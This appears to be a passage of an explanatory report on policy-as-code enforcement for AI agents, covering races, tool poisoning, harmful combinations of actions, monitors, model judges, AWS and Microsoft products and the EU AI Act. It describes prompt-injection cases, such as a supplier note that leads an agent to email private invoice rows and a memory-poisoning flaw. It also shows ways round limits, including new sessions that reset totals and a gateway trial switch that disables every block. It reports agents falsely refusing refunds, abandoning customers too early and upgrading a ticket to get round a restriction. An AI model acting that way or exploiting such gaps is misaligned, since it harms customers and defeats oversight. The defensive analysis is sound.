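| Separate check before the update | 45.5% | 0% |
| Permission checked in another system, other conditions in the update | 9.1% | 0% |
| Update only if the record's version number is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| Update only if the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than having no check because the researchers forced the change to happen after the check ran. When changes arrived at random times, the separate check let through an unsafe update in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with 66% with no check under one of the heaviest loads. A fresh check just before the action therefore protects well against accidents, but not against someone who can choose when to change the record.

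The ideal-looking results in the last row apply only to conditions that someone wrote down. The researchers also tested that check on five dangers they had left out of the conditions, such as deleting a file that another job had just begun to use, and it missed all five in every trial. The version check stopped three of the five because those three changed the record itself. A company that isn't sure it has listed every condition may prefer the version check for irreversible actions, despite the extra refusals.

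The harness also has to supply the version number. When the check used the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe update. Some of the small models tested often miscopied the number, and the wrong number sometimes matched the new version.

### When no transaction covers the action

A database can make a change atomic (all or nothing) only within its own records. A holiday booking involves a flight, a hotel, a hire car and a confirmation email, usually from different companies. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts such actions by whether they can be undone. The software makes the reservations immediately but holds the email back. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the hotel and the car and discards the email.

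This isn't a true transaction, because the hotel may charge a cancellation fee and other people can see the reservation before the software cancels it. If the task includes two irreversible actions, the first may also succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues say that software working above the tools can't make such actions all-or-nothing across different outside services.

Still, the method helped in tests. With faults injected into 30% of tool calls, agents using Atomix completed 17 of 30 retail tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Restoring the agent from a saved checkpoint did about as well, with 16 of 30, but six other methods managed at most 7%. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 invalid emails. These results depend on every call passing through Atomix and on each tool being labelled correctly. If an engineer marks the email tool as reversible,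 emails go out immediately.

Timeouts cause a related problem. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a connection can fail after the request has gone out. LeanGuard's record of approved calls stops a blind second refund, but Soteria returns such errors to the model so that it can retry, which could pay the customer twice. Many payment services accept a unique reference with each request and ignore a second request with the same reference. If a service lacks this feature, the harness should look for the first refund before it allows another. Some services take a while to show new transactions, so for a large refund it may be safer to have a person check.

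### False facts and misleading tools

A check can read the latest record and still approve a bad action, because the record itself may be false. Suppose a company's agent may pay only the bank account on file for each supplier. If anyone with a supplier's login can change that account through a web form, a thief with a stolen password can enter a new one, and the agent's next payment to it will satisfy the rule. The rule should require an account that staff have confirmed by another route, and the form must not be able to set the field that records their confirmation.

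Untrusted text can also end up in stored data that software later trusts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let instructions from a website or document enter the app's saved memories, which are supposed to hold the user's preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. A policy engine that accepted those memories as evidence of the user's wishes would have had the same weakness. Signed data is safer because the signature proves who sent it, but the data can still be false.

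A tool's description can also be misleading. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which each tool comes with a description in ordinary language. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that MCP standardises how agents and tools communicate but does not guarantee what a tool does when it runs. If a tool described as looking up an order also marks the order as read or sends a copy to another company, a rule that permits lookups would allow those actions too.

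Some tools are deliberately deceptive. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. In 5.5% of them, the study found signs of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description or output contains material meant to manipulate the agent.

In Soteria, He and colleagues check a tool's result against its contract. This catches only some of these problems, and only after the tool has run. A tool that cancels the booking and also copies the passenger's details to a stranger would still return the result the contract requires. A company can reduce this risk by reviewing the tool's code, pinning its version, and allowing it to connect only to the booking system.

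## Why a workflow that obeys every rule can still cause harm

The argument that a policy engine makes a workflow safe depends on five premises:

A workflow that obeys every rule can still cause harm if any of five conditions fails. The policy engine must check every action before it runs. The facts it uses must be true, and still current when the action runs. The code must mean what the written rule means, and the rules must cover the harms that matter. The permitted actions must also not add up to a harmful result.

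Therefore, the workflow does no serious harm.
```

The first three premises can fail if an action takes an unchecked route, a record is outdated or a clause is mistranslated. If all three hold, every action obeys the written rules, which is conformance. Safety also requires the last two premises, and improving the engine can't make them true, because a perfect engine can still enforce an incomplete set of rules.

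Missing rules and harmful combinations of actions overlap as causes of harm, because a company could in principle write a rule against every harmful combination. But a reviewer can often find a missing rule by asking what damage each action could do, while the actions in a harmful combination may all look fine individually.

### Harms that nobody listed

Suppose an airline's rules for changing a flight cover fees, fare classes and the customer's confirmation. A parent asks for a cheaper flight for a 12-year-old travelling alone, and the agent finds one with an overnight connection. It quotes the right price, the parent says yes without noticing the connection, and every check passes. The airline may never have written a rule about overnight connections for children because its human staff would have warned the parent. Comparing the code with the policy won't reveal the gap, because the rule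 is missing from both.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls a similar failure in coding agents "harmful success". The agent does what the user asked but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data, with no attacker involved. The finished task may reassure the user, so the damage can go unnoticed.

A systematic search for hazards produces a longer list, which someone then has to deal with. Hong and colleagues' automated hazard analysis produced 5,138 candidate requirements for the medical records assistant, which has only eight named tools. Many must have overlapped, because a language model condensed a random sample of 205 into 77. The researchers then picked 20 of the 77 at random to keep the study manageable. That is reasonable in a study of enforcement, but their policy therefore omits most of the hazards the analysis raised, and a hospital would have to decide what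 to do about those. Their result of zero violations also covers only 23 of the policy's 88 rules.

### Rules that depend on judgement

Other harms are covered only by rules that no program can apply, and people disagree about what some of these rules should require. According to Hong and colleagues, one benchmark requires an agent to ask permission every time it shares private information, while another requires it to judge whether sharing is appropriate in the social context. Under a third, an agent is unsafe if it follows instructions too rigidly and ignores what the user meant. The researchers dispute this for high-stakes work such as updating medical records, where guessing at the user's intent may be riskier than following the instruction. A company can choose one approach and write it as an exact rule, but the engine will then apply that rule even where the other approach would have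 been better.

### Harm done through words

A customer asks for a $600 refund they are entitled to. The agent looks up the booking and wrongly replies that the ticket is non-refundable. The customer believes this and loses $600. The agent's only tool call was the lookup, which the rules permit and which didn't change the database. A check on tool calls has nothing to block, because the harm came from a false reply and a refund that was never issued.

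In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if a forbidden action runs, so their study excludes harm from unsafe text. That definition makes sense for an agent that moves files, but it would be a poor one for a medical assistant, because a nurse could act on bad advice before anyone entered anything in the patient's record.

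The harness can hold replies at the enforcement point, just as it holds tool calls. A program could then check whether every price in a reply also appears in a tool result. This wouldn't catch the false refusal, which contains no price. A better solution for that case is a preset refusal message that the harness sends only when the refund rule has denied the request. But the harness must also block refusals the agent writes in its own words, which requires a program that can recognise a refusal.

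### Forty refunds of $45

A shop lets its agent refund up to $50 at a time without approval. Forty refunds of $45 all satisfy this rule, and together they cost $1,800. A second rule limits the total to $200:

```
per refund:   amount is at most 50
cumulative:   total already refunded + amount is at most 200
```

| Refund | Total if it runs | $50 limit per refund | $200 cumulative limit |
|---|---|---|---|
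| 1st | $45 | allow | allow |
| 4th | $180 | allow | allow |
| 5th | $225 | allow | block |
| 40th, if nothing stopped the earlier ones | $1,800 | allow | block |

The cumulative limit caps the loss at $180 in this example. But the shop must also decide whose refunds count towards the total, and each obvious choice leaves a way around the limit:

| The shop keeps a separate total for each | How to split the forty refunds | Each total | Overall cost |
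|---|---|---|---|
| Customer account | ten accounts, four refunds each | $180 | $1,800 |
| Conversation | ten conversations, four refunds each | $180 | $1,800 |
| Agent | ten agents, four refunds each | $180 | $1,800 |

A fraudster might open the ten accounts deliberately. The split between agents could happen by accident, for instance if the shop runs ten copies of the agent to handle a busy period and each copy keeps its own total. A limit that resets every month creates another loophole, because it allows $180 a month, or $2,160 a year.

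The shop could instead keep a total for each payment card or delivery address, which are harder to multiply, though students who share an address in a hall of residence might then use up each other's allowance. A shop-wide limit on refunds, say $5,000 a day, holds however someone splits the work, provided every agent uses the same total. But a faulty product could bring in $5,000 of genuine claims by noon, and the shop would then refuse everyone else until the next day.

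### Safe agents that are unsafe together

This problem arises with abilities as well as amounts. Suppose one agent can read customers' card details but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send emails but can't read card details. Neither can leak a card number alone, but together they can if the first can pass notes to the second.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this. Two agents that can't reach any forbidden capability separately may reach one together if that capability requires a combination of their abilities. The counterexample is deliberately small, so the proof shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. The paper also argues that designing the individual parts better can't remove the problem. That doesn't rule out a check on the whole system, such as one that tracks card data from the first agent to the second.

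A company cannot solve this with a list of approved agents either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this with a short argument, given here for four agents. Suppose the list must include every agent that belongs to a safe pair, and any two agents on the list must be safe together.

```
A1 with B2 is safe     so A1 and B2 are on the list
A2 with B1 is safe     so A2 and B1 are on the list
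A1 with B1 is unsafe   but both are on the list
```

No such list can exist. According to the paper, if a monitor could read every agent's context, the problem would reduce to checking a single agent. But the agents may belong to different organisations. A shop, for example, can't normally read the context of a customer's shopping agent or find out whether ten customers are using the same one.

### A permitted email with forbidden contents

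Hossain and colleagues give an example with only one agent. A user asks it to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then proposes to email that file to the auditor. The email tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the attachment contains the invoice rows the user wanted to keep private.

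Their monitor records where each file's contents came from, much as FIDES does with labels, and compares the proposed action with the user's original restriction. It returns "unknown" when part of the history is missing. The researchers tested it on 80 violations that depended on earlier steps:

| Version of the monitor | Violations detected |
|---|---|
| Full version | 69 of 80 |
| Without links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 |
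| Without comparison to the user's restriction | 30 of 80 |
| Without a record of the cumulative state | 16 of 80 |

When the monitor also blocked actions, a small Llama agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52. It completed 100 of 120 ordinary runs instead of 104. The test cases came from 24 scripted templates, so the monitor might do worse against an attacker who adapts to it. The monitor also needs a complete record of the agent's actions. When parts of the record were missing and the monitor blocked unknown cases, the agent completed only 76.7% of ordinary runs.

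A monitor with a memory can catch many harmful combinations of actions, but this one relied on the user's restriction. If the user had asked only for "a report for the auditor", the monitor would have had no basis for blocking the email, even if it had traced every invoice row correctly.

### Obeying a rule while defeating its purpose

The airline's agent must get a yes from the customer before it changes a booking. Suppose it asks, "Shall I take care of your return flight?", the customer says yes, and the agent cancels the flight without a refund. The record contains a question, an answer and a matching reservation number, so a check for confirmation passes. But the rule is meant to ensure that the customer agrees to the actual change, and this customer didn't know the flight would be cancelled. A careless summary can have this effect even without any intent to deceive.

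Other rules can fail in the same way. One formula by He and colleagues requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, but an agent that reads the file and ignores an obvious error still satisfies the formula. The airline agent that upgraded a ticket to business class in order to cancel it also used a permitted action to get around a restriction.

A program can make confirmation more reliable by building the question from the proposed call itself, so that the customer sees "Cancel flight, refund $0". Accurate details still don't guarantee a good decision. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged 12 actions, half of them harmful:

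| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with each of these screens.

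Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions. All of these would comply with a rule that requires only human approval. The study didn't test misleading summaries, which would probably lead people to approve even more harmful actions. Real reviewers also see far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did, and may get into the habit of clicking "approve".

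### More rules, or a list of permitted actions

Companies often respond to any of these failures by adding a rule. This often prevents the same failure, as the $200 limit shows. But someone has to think of the harm or suffer it first, and each new rule can also block legitimate work. If each rule wrongly blocked one legitimate action in 200, independently of the others, ten rules would block about 5% of legitimate actions and 50 rules about 22%. Real rules overlap and often apply to only one tool, so the growth is usually slower. Still, a company that adds a rule after every incident should also remove rules that no longer prevent anything.

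The company could instead list what the agent may do and deny everything else. It then only has to recognise safe actions, rather than foresee every harmful one. An agent that answers questions about flight status needs only one or two lookups, so a short list provides strong protection. For open-ended work, such a list is either too short to be useful or too broad to protect anyone. Some general-purpose agents act by clicking and typing on a computer. A rule that permits clicking lets them do almost anything, and a stricter rule would require the company to predict what each click will do.

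A list of permitted actions also leaves the fifth premise untouched, because all forty refunds of $45 were on the list.

### A model as judge

A language model can check a reply to a customer, flag an overnight connection as a bad idea for a child, or flag a vague request for confirmation, all without a rule written in advance for that exact case. But the model may miss the problem, and nobody can prove that it won't.

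In their airline experiment, He and colleagues tested a judge that used the same model as the agent and reviewed each call. Violations fell from 29 to 23 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 28 to 23 with Claude Haiku 4.5, but didn't fall with Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.6. A judge based on the same model may share the agent's misunderstandings. The experiment also counted only violations that a program could detect, so it didn't test the judge on those a program would miss, where a model is most useful.

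How much harm a judge finds also depends on what it can read. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared a judge that read the record of an agent's actions and messages with one that inspected the resulting state of the system. In two test environments, the first judge found 53% of the confirmed harms, while the two together found 94%. In a third environment, the figures were 67% and 77%. A judge can inspect the result only after the action has run, so this method suits test runs and audits better than checks before execution. Both judges also worked from a list of harm types, although a broad type such as "data loss" covers many cases that nobody has described individually.

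### Predicting a violation

Some harm builds up gradually. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves to fetch a parcel. Each action is fine on its own, but the robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A check that reacts only at the ten-minute mark may be too late to prevent a fire.

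ProbGuard, which shares several authors with AgentSpec, estimates the risk earlier. It reduces each moment to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those times, a probability of 16.85%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

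This simplified calculation uses invented numbers. When the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it finishes safely in 70% of cases and leaves in 30%. If it leaves, it returns in time in 80% of cases and stays away too long in 20%.

```
k = risk when the robot is in the kitchen
a = risk when the robot is away

k = 0.3 × a
a = 0.2 + 0.8 × k

so k is about 0.08 and a is about 0.26
```

The chance of staying safe is about 92% in the kitchen and 74% once the robot has left. If the monitor must intervene whenever this chance drops below 90%, it acts as soon as the robot leaves. With a threshold of 70%, it doesn't act at that point.

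Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two kinds of intervention on simulated household tasks, with gpt-4o-mini as the agent:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
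| Warn the agent and let it reconsider | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings gave a much better balance than stopping the agent at the lowest threshold, with about half as many unsafe runs and nearly the same completion rate. But a 14% rate of unsafe behaviour is still high, and the strictest setting prevented most harm only because it blocked most of the agent's work.

In a driving simulator whose software didn't use a language model, the monitor warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead at the 70% threshold, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the 30% threshold, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

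ProbGuard bases its predictions on only 30 recorded runs per task or scenario. For the household robot, a formal guarantee would take at least 530, according to the paper's analysis. An attacker may also behave unlike anyone in the recordings. More fundamentally, an expert still has to define the unsafe state. ProbGuard could warn a shop that a customer is approaching the $200 limit, but someone would first have to recognize that the shop needs a limit.

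### Decision Gate: code and a model together

*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a decision gate named JevAct. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the written policy into checks for each tool that changes data. Python code handles facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. Yes-or-no questions cover facts in the conversation, and a logical rule combines the answers. In simplified form, the rule for cancelling a booking is:

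```
allow if  the agent has identified the customer
     and  the agent has retrieved the right reservation
     and  no segment has been flown
     and  the customer has given a reason
     and  at least one ground for cancelling applies
     and  the customer asked for the cancellation
     and  the customer confirmed its details
```

The code runs first. Then a small open model, Kev-27B, answers the questions with probabilities instead of text. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less, which keeps false blocks rare. If a check fails, the agent receives the reason and can revise its proposal.

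The gate also covers one kind of harm done through words, which is giving up on a customer's problem too early. Agents often do this in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. When an agent tries to hand the customer to a human or writes that nothing more can be done, Kev-27B looks for troubleshooting steps that the agent hasn't tried. The researchers turned this check off for the airline tasks because, in earlier tests, it had flagged 26% of hand-offs in conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

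They ran each task three times, with and without the gate. The table shows a selection of the 23 comparisons:

| Agent and tasks | Solved in all three runs, no gate | Solved in all three runs, with gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, telecom | 39.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, telecom | 74.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4.1, airline | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 72.0% | 76.0% |
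| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, airline | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1, function calling | 38.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, function calling | 61.5% | 61.6% |

All eight agents, including one of the newest models, improved on the telecom tasks. But GPT-4.1 simulated the customers in these tests, and the telecom gain disappeared when another model played the customer. The researchers had also revised the troubleshooting checklist after reviewing results, so the telecom figures may be somewhat inflated.

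A smaller test on the airline tasks measured the parts of the gate separately, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task. The success rate was 50% without the gate, 57.1% with only the model's questions, 68% with only the code and 72% with both. Asking the agent to reconsider every change, right or wrong, left the rate at 50%. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, reconsidering every change helped as much as the full gate, so the gate's verdicts may have added nothing for that agent.

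The gate doesn't guarantee that an agent follows the rules. An agent gets two chances to revise a change to the database, and its next proposal then runs without a check. This happens even when the code has found a definite violation, such as a flown segment. A company could easily make rejections for those violations final and keep the limited retries for the model's less certain objections.

The paper also measures how many wrong calls the rules miss. Of 260 airline calls the researchers labelled, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those failed none of the compiled questions. The questions represent the airline's policy, but a call can comply with the policy and still not be what the customer asked for. Kev-27B flagged 32 of the 101 wrong calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones, so its flags were usually right, but the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a call was correct.

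### What a conformance guarantee is worth

Conformance still has value. Hong and colleagues argue that a company facing severe losses from a single incident needs to know whether it can rule out certain actions, even when someone is attacking the agent. The company can't learn this from how the agent usually behaves.

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 requests a year and tries to delete a patient database once in every 10,000, or ten times a year. A judge that catches 95% of these attempts would miss one every two years on average. An attacker who can keep rewording the request might get one through much sooner. A symbolic rule that blocks the deletion tool stops every attempt, as long as the first three premises hold. For a rule about polite wording, one failure every two years would hardly matter, so the guarantee would add little.

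The value of the guarantee depends on how much of the total risk comes from the listed violations. If they account for $90,000 of an expected $100,000 in yearly losses, perfect enforcement removes most of the risk, but if they account for only $10,000, it removes a tenth, and a report of zero violations may give managers false confidence. An agent that only issues refunds is probably closer to the first case, while an assistant with a browser and an email account is closer to the second.

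The guarantee can also limit the damage the refund agent does. With the shop-wide limit, the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 in refunds in a day, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The shop doesn't need to predict how the model will behave to decide whether it could survive that loss.

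## How organisations and regulators use encoded rules

A $5,000 daily limit on refunds protects a shop only if nobody can raise it without authorisation. An organisation has to decide who may write, approve and retire each encoded rule, and who may grant exceptions to it. A policy engine can't make these decisions or determine whether the rules satisfy the law.

### Who owns a rule

At the airline, the customer service department might decide what the cancellation rule requires, while an engineer writes the Cedar code. Someone other than the engineer should approve each change, because an engineer under pressure to fix a stuck booking could delete the restriction that blocks it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and to keep records of what the agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt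 on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

Keeping the rules outside the agent's code makes it easier to divide these jobs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) presents this as an advantage of its product, because security, compliance and operations teams can set rules without changing that code. But a rule change can also break a working agent, so those teams should tell its developers about a change before it takes effect.

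Consultants may write some of the rules. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), told the company's partner firms that customers "need your help" to put its new agent controls in place. Even if a consultant knows the industry well, the airline needs an employee who can explain each rule after the consultant leaves.

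Retiring a rule is difficult if nobody remembers its purpose. A rule that hasn't blocked anything for a year may be obsolete, or it may guard against a rare disaster, and the log looks the same in both cases. When a rule is created, its owner should therefore record the harm it is meant to prevent.

### When rules conflict

Suppose an airline forbids refunds above $500, its support team permits refunds up to $1,000, and one employee forbids their own agent to refund more than $200. In Cedar, any applicable `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule:

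| Refund | Company's `forbid` | Team's `permit` | Employee's `forbid` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | doesn't apply | applies | doesn't apply | allow |
| $300 | doesn't apply | applies | applies | deny |
| $800 | applies | applies | applies | deny |

The strictest rule applies, whoever wrote it, which suits a company that lets its teams and employees tighten its rules but not loosen them. However, the engine doesn't rank the company above the team. If the company had never written its $500 limit, the team's `permit` rule would allow an $800 refund for all other employees. Because adding a `permit` rule extends an agent's powers, a company should let fewer people add `permit` rules than `forbid` rules.

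An agent may also have different permissions from the employee it works for. According to Observer, Garman thinks the agent should have at most the employee's permissions, and often fewer. The enforcement point can apply this by allowing an action only if both the agent and the employee are permitted to take it. Otherwise, an employee who isn't allowed to see salaries could learn them by asking an agent that is.

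### Recording an exception

Now suppose the law requires the airline to pay one passenger $800. A new `permit` rule won't help, because the company's `forbid` rule overrides it. Someone might be tempted to delete the limit for an afternoon, which would lift it for every other customer too. It is safer to build exceptions into the rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"RefundTicket", resource)
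when { context.amount > 500 }
unless {
  context has waiver &&
  context.waiver.ticket == resource &&
  context.amount <= context.waiver.maxAmount
};
```

The harness fills in `waiver` from a register that the agent can't change. Each entry should show who granted the exception, why, for which ticket and amount, and when it expires. The harness should cancel the entry once the agent has used it. The employee with the $200 limit still couldn't make this refund and would have to pass it to a colleague.

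The register is useful later as well. If staff have granted 50 exceptions for the same reason, the rule itself probably needs to change.

### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents, and its policy feature has been generally available since March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a policy engine attached to a gateway between agents and tools. The engine checks each request that reaches the gateway against rules written in Cedar, denies it unless a rule permits it, and logs the decision. According to an AWS blog post, the rules cover only tool traffic that goes through the gateway, so the customer has to block any other route.

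AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how a customer can run a single rule in shadow mode on live requests and count how often it would have changed the verdict. The customer can then activate the rule and later return it to shadow mode without deleting it.

The engine evaluates each trial rule separately, so a useful rule can look unnecessary. Say the airline's agent can't make group bookings, and the airline tries out two rules together, one that permits group bookings and one that forbids groups above 20. The `forbid` rule would change no verdicts, because the engine already denies every group booking by default. It would have an effect only once the `permit` rule is active.

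The gateway has a separate trial setting that overrides the settings of individual rules. When it is on, the gateway blocks nothing, even if individual rules are still set to "active". This helps when a faulty rule is blocking every cancellation, but it also lets one person suspend all the rules at once. A company should tightly restrict who can change this setting and send an alert whenever someone turns it on. AWS's sample command for creating a rule also includes an option to ignore all validation findings, so a company should decide who may use that too.

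### Rules that depend on an earlier approval

For rules that depend on earlier calls, which Cedar can't remember, AgentCore supports Dogwood, an AWS language that extends Cedar. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example about selling shares, shown here in simplified notation:

```
permit SellShares
when   an ApproveSale call in the past hour returned "approved"
and    that call was for the same resource, stock and number of shares
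```

An agent with approval to sell 10 shares therefore can't sell 1,000. But the rule doesn't use up the approval, so it seems to allow the same sale repeatedly for an hour. A second rule could limit the number of sales, since Dogwood can count earlier calls. The example also doesn't check who gave the approval. If the agent can call `ApproveSale` and that tool approves requests without asking anyone, the rule offers no protection.

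The engine tracks calls only within a session, and the caller chooses the session's ID. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so a caller could get around a limit on total refunds by starting another session, just as if each conversation had a separate total. The engine can check only the previous 24 hours, so an approval from Friday no longer counts on Monday. If the customer adds or updates a rule that depends on earlier calls, AWS ends current sessions, and agents have to obtain their approvals again. This is safer than applying new rules to an old history, but it is a good reason to avoid changing these rules at busy times.

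According to InfoQ (2026), Cedar's formal analysis tools don't work on a rule set that contains rules about earlier calls. A company could still analyse its other rules separately. If all the rules about earlier calls are `forbid` rules, that analysis shows the most the agent could be allowed to do, because a `forbid` rule can only take permissions away.

### Microsoft's governance architecture

Microsoft's architecture covers much more than checks on actions. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* describes nine areas, including data, security, identity and agents. It also describes four functions: policy (setting requirements), control (applying them while the system runs), visibility (monitoring and recording the system's behaviour) and proof (using audits to turn the records into evidence).

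Some of the controls in Microsoft's gateway resemble those in AWS's. Microsoft's gateway can authenticate callers, limit how often they use a tool and log their requests, without changes to the agent or the tool. The design also includes checkpoints on an agent's inputs, model calls, tool calls and outputs, and an organisation can require human approval for higher-impact actions.

Much of this isn't policy-as-code in the sense used for the airline. A limit on requests per minute slows down an agent that is cancelling bookings wrongly, but it doesn't check whether a passenger has flown. The wider architecture does help with a different problem. A company can't write rules for agents it doesn't know it has, so Microsoft advises customers to keep a complete inventory of their agents.

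### Documented features and broader claims

The AWS documentation explains in detail how its engine reaches a verdict, and a customer can test most of that explanation. It also uses the phrase "strong guarantees", which is justified for the verdicts but not for the outcome.

According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), AWS Greenlight, still in preview in December 2026, uses a language model to draft rules from a company's documents and call logs. The service reportedly also looks for conflicts and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach, and shows which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked. It later proposes updates based on agents' recent behaviour, and people review them. This review matters because an update based on past behaviour could turn a bad habit into a rule.

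In *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, Mzekandaba (2026) reports that Garman argued for the service by saying an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. The figure is about 37% if errors are independent and any single error ruins the job. Checking actions against rules would prevent only the errors that violate a rule.

Bice, who spoke for AWS in the Czech Computertrends article *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, said that Greenlight's proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has modelled, that customers must choose the rules themselves, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. His account is more careful than the article's summary, which credits Greenlight with "mathematical certainty". One of Bice's examples was a rule never to leave a passenger stranded. Before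 anyone can prove that an agent obeys this rule, the airline has to define "stranded", for instance by deciding whether a passenger with a seat on tomorrow's flight counts.

No independent evaluation of AgentCore's policy feature, Greenlight or Microsoft's architecture appears to be public. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology firm LoanLogics have only announced plans to use Greenlight. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers need ways to test a provider's controls, especially when the same provider supplies the infrastructure and the agent software. She also sees an unsolved problem for companies whose agents run on several providers' systems, each with its own controls.

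### What a decision log proves

A useful log entry for one of the airline's cancellations might look like this:

```
time       1 December 2026, 14:03:22
rules      cancellation rules, version 42
request    cancel reservation QX7R2P
facts      booked 180 minutes ago, economy, no segment flown
verdict    allow, under the 24-hour rule
```

An auditor can run version 42 on the same facts and should get the same verdict. If the log is complete and nobody has altered it, the entry proves which rules the engine applied and why they allowed the request. It doesn't prove that the facts were true, that the cancellation went through, or that 24 hours was a sensible limit, and it doesn't cover actions that never reached the engine.

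The version number is easy to overlook. AgentCore's metrics identify each rule by an ID, which can stay the same when a customer changes the rule. In AWS's example, a filter keeps its ID while the score above which it blocks a message drops from 0.7 to 0.65. A message that scored 0.68 would pass before the change and be blocked after it, so an auditor with only the ID couldn't tell which verdict was correct. The company should keep every version of each rule and the time it took effect. Since AWS says that a change takes a few seconds to apply, even that record may not show which version applied to a request made just after a change.

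### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems. The airline's booking agent probably isn't one, but an agent that screens the airline's job applicants would be. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. An employer that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes as the first formal amendments. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU laws regulate. Some articles still give the original date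 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2026.

Three articles bear directly on encoded rules. The table summarises them as the EU adopted them in 2024:

| Article | Duty | How encoded rules can help | What they can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Keep identifying known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and reduce them to an acceptable level | Block known dangerous actions | The search for new risks, and the decision about what is acceptable |
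| 12, record-keeping | Record events automatically throughout the system's life | Log each proposed action and verdict | A record of events outside the check, such as how the model ranked the applicants |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Hold an action until a person decides | A person with enough knowledge, time and authority to refuse |

For the hiring agent, a rule could block every rejection email until a recruiter approves it. That would support human oversight, but it wouldn't show that the ranking behind the rejections was fair. Microsoft claims one of its products "automates adherence to more than 100 regulatory frameworks". Software can collect evidence and track tasks for many laws at once, but duties like those in Article 9 still require human judgement.

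### Why "appropriate" and "proportionate" resist encoding

Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. A program can check the six-month minimum by comparing two dates, but whether six months is appropriate depends on how the system is used. For example, if rejected applicants usually complain after eight months, logs that the company deletes after six won't help them.

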